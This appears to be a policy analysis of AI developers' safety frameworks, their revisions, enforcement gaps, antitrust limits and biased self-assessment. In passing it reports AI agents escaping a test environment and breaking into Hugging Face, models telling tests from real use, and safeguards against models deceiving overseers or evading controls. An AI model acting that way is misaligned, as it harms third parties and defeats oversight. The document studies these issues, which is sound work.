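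2. During internal deployment, employees use the model in their ordinary work. It can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect it if it does not.
3. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

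The internal stage matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. The advisory group may check decisions at each stage, but it apparently doesn't have to check them all.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for "structured safety documentation" before the company continues a frontier training run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

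OpenAI promises that after a major release it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked danger and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them. Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report, discloses where it has removed something, and gives the full version to at least 200 employees. If the redactions in a report on a highly capable model prevent readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions, an outside reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly. The trust can also request an outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate pilot, begun in November 2026, in which outside evaluators work inside the company.

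### Reporting a breach

Suppose an employee believes that the tests on the biology model were too easy. At Anthropic, she can report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. She can also make an informal inquiry first, an option Anthropic announced in March 2026. The alternative recipient matters because the officer interprets the policy and approves decisions under it, so her complaint may be about the officer. If it is, at least one recipient must be a board member.

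Anthropic promises to investigate reports of possible breaches, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board on all such reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public. A confirmed breach could therefore stay private, like the letters that American medical boards send to doctors instead of charging them. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

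OpenAI lets any employee raise a concern and promises to investigate and correct confirmed violations. Its framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board. Under its newer disclosure policy, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides. That policy helps when a model misbehaves visibly, but it is less clear that it would cover an employee who thinks managers interpreted a test result too generously.

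| Step | Who decides at Anthropic | Who decides at OpenAI | Where judgment is widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers and thresholds | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Significantly help"; "meaningful" assistance |
| Tests | Internal experts | Staff, with deep dives at the advisory group's request | Anthropic's choice of tests, since none is fixed in advance |
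| Whether the model meets a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Advisory group | "Holistic judgment"; "significantly more capable" |
| Whether safeguards suffice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, advised by the advisory group | "Strong argument"; "sufficiently minimize"; "comparable" effort or cost |
| Release | The same two, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | What counts as a "major role" |
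| Response to a breach | Company investigates and updates the board | Company investigates | Whether to tell the public |

### How twelve published frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides how much to accept, how it reduces them, and how it governs the process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary provision. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

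The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
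| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

These numbers look worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, and other industries took decades to develop the practices behind it. It is fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies have already put in writing. A framework that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies in other industries have long had both, so the novelty of AI does not explain why they are missing here.

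The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and it reviews a safety case before publicly launching a model that has reached one. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four dangers they looked for: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But they also found that the framework relied heavily on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its governance score was among the lowest.

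Meta was more specific about how harm might happen. One of its scenarios is an AI that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, also published concrete scenarios, but it scored lowest of the twelve on reducing risks.

The study has some weaknesses as a ranking. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model.

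Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may take more precautions than it publishes, or break the promises it does publish. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Assessments that cover more than the frameworks can rank companies differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again came first and Meta rose to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

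## Whether AI developers share the conditions that made professions lenient

A developer can interpret vague safety rules in its own favour for years if outsiders cannot see what it did or have no way to object. Six conditions put professions in the same position: exclusive expertise, deference, shared reputation, control of the evidence, outsiders' limited ability to discover misconduct, and the lack of a backstop regulator. AI developers share some of these conditions but, unlike professions, have no body that can punish members or take away their licences.

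### Expertise and evidence

Outsiders know a good deal about AI. University researchers, government institutes and independent testers can examine any model that the public can use. Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Many people can test a chatbot by asking it the same dangerous question, whereas a patient cannot repeat an operation to find out whether the surgeon made a mistake.

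Outsiders lack access to the evidence. Only the developer can see its unreleased models, its training data, its internal test results and the incidents on its own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some models before release, but Rost points out that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time and that the Institute cannot block a release. This gap is easier to close than the one in medicine, because training someone to judge a surgeon takes many years, whereas a developer could let in a qualified tester tomorrow, and several have pledged to do so. AI developers therefore have full control of the evidence, but their expertise is only partly exclusive.

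Developers do not fully understand their own models. Tests can reveal a model's dangerous abilities but cannot prove that it has none. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Doctors long argued that the uncertainty of their work called for loose regulation, and AI developers can make the same argument with some reason. But this uncertainty also makes it easier for a company to justify interpreting a result in its own favour.

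In an April 2026 paper, Rost uses the term "self-referential opacity" for what happens when developers govern themselves. Rost judges accountability by whether outsiders can observe an organisation's conduct, and whether some body can demand a justification and impose consequences. On this test, Rost rates the American medical device regulator and the international nuclear inspectorate as strong, and voluntary AI commitments as failing. One of Rost's examples is Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision. Some observers thought it weakened the policy, but no outside body could make the company justify the change.

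Rost's rating is convincing on justification and consequences but too harsh on observation, because outsiders can check released models themselves. Rost also rates the commitments mostly without considering the laws that build on them.

Outsiders are also more likely to discover faults in public use than in private use. Users quickly find and share the faults of a released model, but faults in an unreleased one usually become known only through a leak or the company's own disclosure. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, mentions a safety test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The victim of an intrusion like that may notice it. If the agents had done the same damage on OpenAI's own servers, outsiders might never have heard of it. AI developers therefore partly share the condition of weak outside discovery, which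 matters more as companies put models to work internally before releasing them.

### How far others defer to developers

In Arrow's account, patients trusted physicians because they believed physicians knew best. The public trusts AI companies much less. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, more than half of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Leading AI researchers also disagree publicly about how dangerous the technology is, so developers cannot appeal to settled professional opinion.

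Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the developers' own staff. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed. By contrast, the doctors in Freidson's group practice kept their complaints about a colleague to themselves. But public dissent does not start a disciplinary process. Rost notes that when OpenAI dissolved a safety team in 2024 and senior researchers left, no accountability mechanism took effect.

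Politicians distrust the companies' motives too, which can lead to less supervision as well as more. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that several Democratic leaders want sweeping regulation. But President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why industry leaders would ask for rules that he thinks could bankrupt them.

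American policy still relies heavily on the companies. The White House commitments that Duball describes left them to police themselves. Earlier, 李 reports, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Officials also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, much of which belongs to the developers, the public may come to harm.

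Courts owe AI developers less deference than they have given doctors. An American judge hearing a negligence claim against an AI company could follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find that the whole industry's precautions were inadequate. Overall, developers partly share the deference that professions have received. They have a good deal of influence over what officials know, but the public has little trust in them.

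### Whether rivals expose or imitate one another

An AI developer may gain customers from a competitor's failure, which gives it a reason to publicise the failure, whereas doctors lose some of their patients' trust when a colleague's misconduct becomes public. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4's missing model card, and xAI published one the next month. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published the results, including cases in which a model complied too readily with attempts to misuse it.

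However, rivals are limited as watchdogs. They can normally test only what the public can use, and readers may reasonably suspect their motives. They also share some of the damage from a scandal, because a serious accident at one company could bring strict regulation for all of them. Fear of such regulation made nuclear utilities stricter with each other, but they hardly competed, whereas AI developers do. Huamani describes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

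So far, developers have copied both strict and loose practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first, and others followed. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced extra precautions against biological misuse. They may have been imitating one another, or their models may have reached similar abilities at about the same time.

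Competition has had the opposite effect on promises to stop. OpenAI has its competitor clause, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. This suggests that strict practices spread when they let a company keep releasing models and weaken when they could stop it from competing. There are too few companies and cases to be confident of that.

AI developers partly share a reputation, but rivalry between them probably has a stronger effect. Rivalry makes them less likely to cover up for each other and more likely to be lenient with themselves.

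### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

The industry already has a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum identifies good safety practices, supports the development of standards, advances safety research, and helps companies share information with each other and with governments and academics. It concentrates on serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

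Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can build or deploy frontier models, has a record of taking safety seriously and will contribute to the Forum's work. But the Forum's published mandates include no power to inspect, fine or expel members. Expulsion would do a developer little harm, since it can sell models without belonging. Responsible Care had similar weaknesses in its early years, but the Forum, unlike the chemical industry's association, does not lobby.

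The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do more. In July, Hassabis proposed a body that would vet models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The more modest version now under discussion would, according to 李, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what companies must do to meet their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself, and Stan reports that the companies have not set out what enforcement powers it would have.

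It is also unclear who would belong. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although the standards could cover their models later if those models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the rules could keep out smaller competitors, which is a reasonable worry given what North Carolina's dentists did. One person who had worked with the Forum had a different criticism, telling 李's source that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

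The biggest difference between the AI safety group and the brokers' regulator is that the group has no public authority above it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are going ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal involvement, and the White House had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. No US federal agency is charged with supervising frontier developers. Laws in California, New York and the European Union do give public authorities some powers, so developers only partly lack a backstop regulator.

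### How antitrust law limits collective discipline

Developers that tried to discipline one another could face antitrust challenges. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their actual effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

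Public safety does not readily count as a justification for restricting competition under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves buyers, so an industry cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

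The Court had also ruled against private punishment in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress manufacturers had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs and set up their own tribunals to deal with violations. The Court held that they could not do this even if the copying was unlawful.

Under these principles, developers could probably warn each other about a new way around safeguards or agree on how to test for dangerous abilities, since customers benefit from reliable standards. Jointly cutting off a rival that failed the tests would be legally riskier, and agreeing to release better models more slowly would be riskier still, because it directly limits competition to improve products. FINRA can expel brokerage firms because Congress gave it a role in enforcing the law and the SEC supervises it. A private standards authority would lack that legal protection, so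 operating without government oversight may also make it harder for the authority to punish anyone.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They want an injunction and triple damages.

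Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and the complaint treats this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

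The plaintiffs' case is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement at all. An executive can support a slowdown without promising to delay anything. Their better evidence is that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but the companies could have been discussing common standards without agreeing on a pace.

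The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, so antitrust law is no excuse for a developer to break its own framework. The law matters only when developers agree to restrain themselves together or try to restrain a rival.

### The argument over a waiver

The request for a waiver has met strong resistance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and relief from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026)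 call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Supporters of legal relief mostly want something narrower than permission for AI companies to slow down together. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for safe harbours, which would define the kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that would not expose companies to legal action. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026.

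Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field. But Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law leaves more room for coordination than the waiver debate suggests, and sets out several routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. On that view, developers could agree on tests and incident reporting now, and ask the agencies for an opinion before adding penalties.

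### No licence to lose

A medical board can end a doctor's career by revoking their licence, but AI researchers need no licence to train a model, test it for dangerous abilities or approve its safeguards. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but few employers require membership. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than a hundred people had taken it.

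A developer can dismiss someone who hides a bad test result, but a rival may hire that person without learning why they left. Brokerage firms often hire advisers dismissed for misconduct even though a public database records it.

A licence can also protect a professional who resists an employer. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge can say that signing would put their licence at risk, and any other licensed engineer would have to refuse too. An AI researcher who refuses to approve a model can only object or resign, and the company can ask somebody else.

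Licensing AI researchers would be difficult because the field changes quickly and nobody has settled what a competent safety test requires. It would also create a profession that might protect its own members.

### The verdicts beside medicine and nuclear power

In this table, "present" means that a condition favouring leniency exists. The medical and nuclear columns describe the United States.

| Condition | AI developers | Medicine | Nuclear power |
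|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive expertise | Partly present: outsiders have skill but little access | Present | Partly present: the regulator has its own experts |
| Control of evidence | Present | Present | Partly present: federal inspectors work at the plants |
| Weak outside discovery | Partly present: faults in public models surface quickly | Partly present: some patients sue | Absent: the regulator and INPO both inspect |
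| Deference | Partly present: low trust, but policy relies on companies | Present | Partly present: the regulator relies on some of INPO's work |
| Shared reputation | Partly present: rivals can also gain from a failure | Present | Present, but it made utilities stricter |
| No backstop regulator | Partly present: some state and European powers | Partly present: boards are public, but doctors usually run them | Absent |
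| No body that can punish | Present | Absent | Absent |
| No individual licence | Present | Absent | Absent for reactor operators |

The table does not show how much each condition matters. A shared reputation, for example, can lead to either leniency or strictness.

### Without a guild's shelter or its discipline

An optimist could argue that AI has no professional body that would protect a careless developer. The developer's rivals want its customers, its staff criticise it in public, and few people assume it knows best. Leniency in the professions depended on colleagues keeping quiet, and AI developers cannot count on that. Leaks from AI companies are also fairly common, which makes a cover-up riskier.

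A pessimist could reply that the AI industry lacks even the professions' means of discipline. Doctors on a medical board may sympathise with the accused, but they are judging someone else, and they can take away a licence. When an AI developer decides whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, no peer from outside the company votes on the decision, and no industry body can punish the developer for getting it wrong.

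Each argument is right about some decisions. Rivalry and public suspicion are most effective at making developers enforce their rules when the public can see the fault, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions. They do much less to stop a developer from interpreting an internal test generously. The pessimist has the better case there, because frameworks leave developers the most freedom in how they interpret those tests.

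The history of American medicine also gives reason to doubt that AI developers will enforce their own rules. The medical boards that became stricter under outside pressure already had the power to suspend and remove doctors. AI developers now face similar pressure and can respond by publishing or promising more, but the industry has no board that could penalise them.

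## How the wording and reading of AI safety frameworks have shifted

A developer that finds one of its safety rules too costly does not have to break it. It can rewrite the rule or interpret it differently, and it needs no outsider's permission to do either. A self-written rule can drift in at least five ways:

- Redefining a threshold as it nears. The developer raises the level of ability that triggers stronger protection when its models are close to that level.
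- Turning a duty into a goal. The developer replaces a promise to do something with a plan to try.
- Adding a competitor clause. The developer makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do.
- Narrowing the list of dangers. The developer stops setting thresholds for a risk it used to track.
- Resolving ambiguity in its own favour. The wording stays the same, but the developer picks the cheaper of two possible meanings.

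Any of these changes can be sensible. The first thresholds, written in 2023, were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and some were bad. But a developer could write the same text whether it was honestly correcting a mistake or serving its own interests.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause" scaling or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its protections, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy made one narrow exception for the conduct of others. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global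 catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception and no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

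According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Version 2.0 also let up to six months of improvements to a model accumulate between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter cycle had left teams too little time to improve their tests. The same version downgraded a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, so that reaching it triggered only more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger protections.

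In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise from version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early review of the policy, had singled out a requirement of this kind as particularly valuable.

Version 2.2 followed on May 14, 2025, and narrowed the list of attackers that the third level of security, ASL-3, had to stop. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that biological misuse was more likely to come from users who got past its safeguards. That may be right, but the new exclusion also settled a disagreement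 in favour of the standard Anthropic could meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, later said that people had disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered technically skilled employees, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the commitment to pause. It also moved some of the hardest requirements, such as security against state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap presents the company's own plans as public goals, not "hard commitments". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict future protections that it could lower if rivals were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if rivals match them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic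 kept the protections already in place but weakened what it promised for more dangerous models.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's successive thresholds for automated AI research show how much a few words can matter. The 2023 policy had no such threshold, and version 2.0 added one. The versions since then compare as follows:

| Version | What meets the threshold | Main change |
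|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Upper level: "dramatic acceleration" in scaling | Splits one threshold into two |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could fit two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one | Drops the lower level |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without AI's help | Adds the replacement test and changes the baseline |
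| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the "fastest rate of extended progress" seen without much help from AI | Makes the second test harder to meet |

The change in February was the most important. Once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the requirement, though it recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold. Karnofsky wrote at the time that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher threshold within two years; the lower one was presumably closer.

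The later edits are harder to judge, so an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose AI progress averaged 10 units a year from 2018 to 2024, which was also the fastest sustained pace before AI tools contributed much. Suppose also that progress is now 12 units a year, but would have fallen to 6 without AI tools.

- Version 3.0 requires twice the historical pace, or 20 units, so 12 is not enough.
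- Version 3.1 requires twice the pace expected without AI, or 12 units, so this case meets the doubling test.
- Version 3.4 requires both 12 units and 20 units, so the case fails again.

Version 3.4 also replaced "could lead" with "seems likely to lead" in the requirement that the trend point to even faster progress. Both edits can only make a finding of acceleration rarer, because anything that passes the new test would have passed the old one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI tools that only offset a slowdown might not produce it. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

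That explanation is reasonable, and in this example the July version gives the same result as the February version. The April wording therefore looks more like a drafting mistake that Anthropic corrected than part of a steady loosening. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had called its changes "mostly clarificatory", even though the new baseline could reverse the result for the same model. Readers who relied on that description would have missed the difference.

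### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and added its competitor clause in April 2025. The clause was stricter than Anthropic's exception at the time, which let Anthropic act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already crossed one.

In the April revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change people's beliefs, from its list of dangers. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a group of risks that it studies without setting thresholds, and made AI self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. The argument about persuasion is weaker, because OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision.

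In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, where it would have to halt further development until it specified adequate safeguards. But according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI determined on August 7 that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. It announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1.

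Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to Astra and to the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. A company invites suspicion when it rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to constrain it, but OpenAI announced stricter measures with the rewrite, including tighter isolation of models in training and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Whether the new text keeps the duty to halt will be the most revealing detail.

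Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. In February, it added thresholds for models that might deceive their overseers. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them, which is a milder form of competitor clause. In September, it added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, five months after OpenAI had removed the closely related category of persuasion. Both decisions may have been sincere, but what the field had learned can't explain both of them.

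### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also change what a rule requires without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating it applied as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards a High rating required.

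The dispute concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its overseers or evades their controls. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model with this rating might bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

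The Midas Project, a watchdog, interpreted the wording to mean that the High rating alone triggered the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report.

The text favours the Midas Project's reading. It mentions autonomy in the description of the risk, not in the requirement, and none of the other safeguards in that row depends on autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, because the heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and a safeguard may be pointless if its risk is absent. But that reading made the safeguard depend on autonomy when, according to the framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out the dangers of autonomy well enough to set a threshold for it. OpenAI also published its clarification alongside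 the model that benefited from it. If the drafters had always meant the narrower rule, they should have fixed the wording before a model reached High.

No authority appears to have ruled on which reading was correct, so the violation remains an allegation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts had raised the question again after the Hugging Face attack. That attack involved different, experimental models, so it can't settle the February dispute, but it showed why safeguards matter before release. In November, California sued over the attack under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped their test environment.

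*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project has also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had promised for the Astra models. This second allegation is simpler because, if true, it means OpenAI missed a duty rather than reinterpreting one.

### How sincere people misjudge in their own favour

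All of these episodes could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Participants were paired as plaintiff and defendant and tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, a judge's award would apply. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the award, with a bonus for a close guess. Both sides had read the same evidence, but the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

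In a second experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence and others afterwards. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600 for those who knew from the start and $6,900 for those who found out later. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second. The bias therefore came mostly from how people read the evidence, not from a decision to bargain hard. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failed negotiations from 35% to 4%, while warning them about the bias did not help.

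Professionals show the same tendency. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 working auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined they had been hired by the company, and others by an outside investor. The first group was about 30% more likely to conclude that the company's accounts followed the rules, although no real client or fee was involved. In an auditing game run by the accounting researcher Ronald King, however, the bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to a group with its own norms.

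Employees of an AI developer know which side they are on before they see any test results. They also have far more at stake than a few dollars, and the evidence about a model's abilities is at least as ambiguous as an accounting case. But a company can have many people check a decision, some of whom may care more about safety than about the launch. The experiments suggest that a reviewer whose job is to find weaknesses is more useful than a general reminder to be objective.

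### The developers' case for revision

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and the company would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the choice of whether to pause alone, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

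*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) puts more weight on learning from experience. In Karnofsky's view, the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Making models resist attempts to extract help with biological weapons required many departments to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without the policy. Later goals seemed out of reach. Protecting models against the best-equipped states, for example, might have meant pausing for years. Staff could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. Karnofsky also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose.

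His strongest point is that a company is less willing to declare a threshold met when doing so brings heavy burdens. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Reducing the burdens that follow an honest finding does address this problem.

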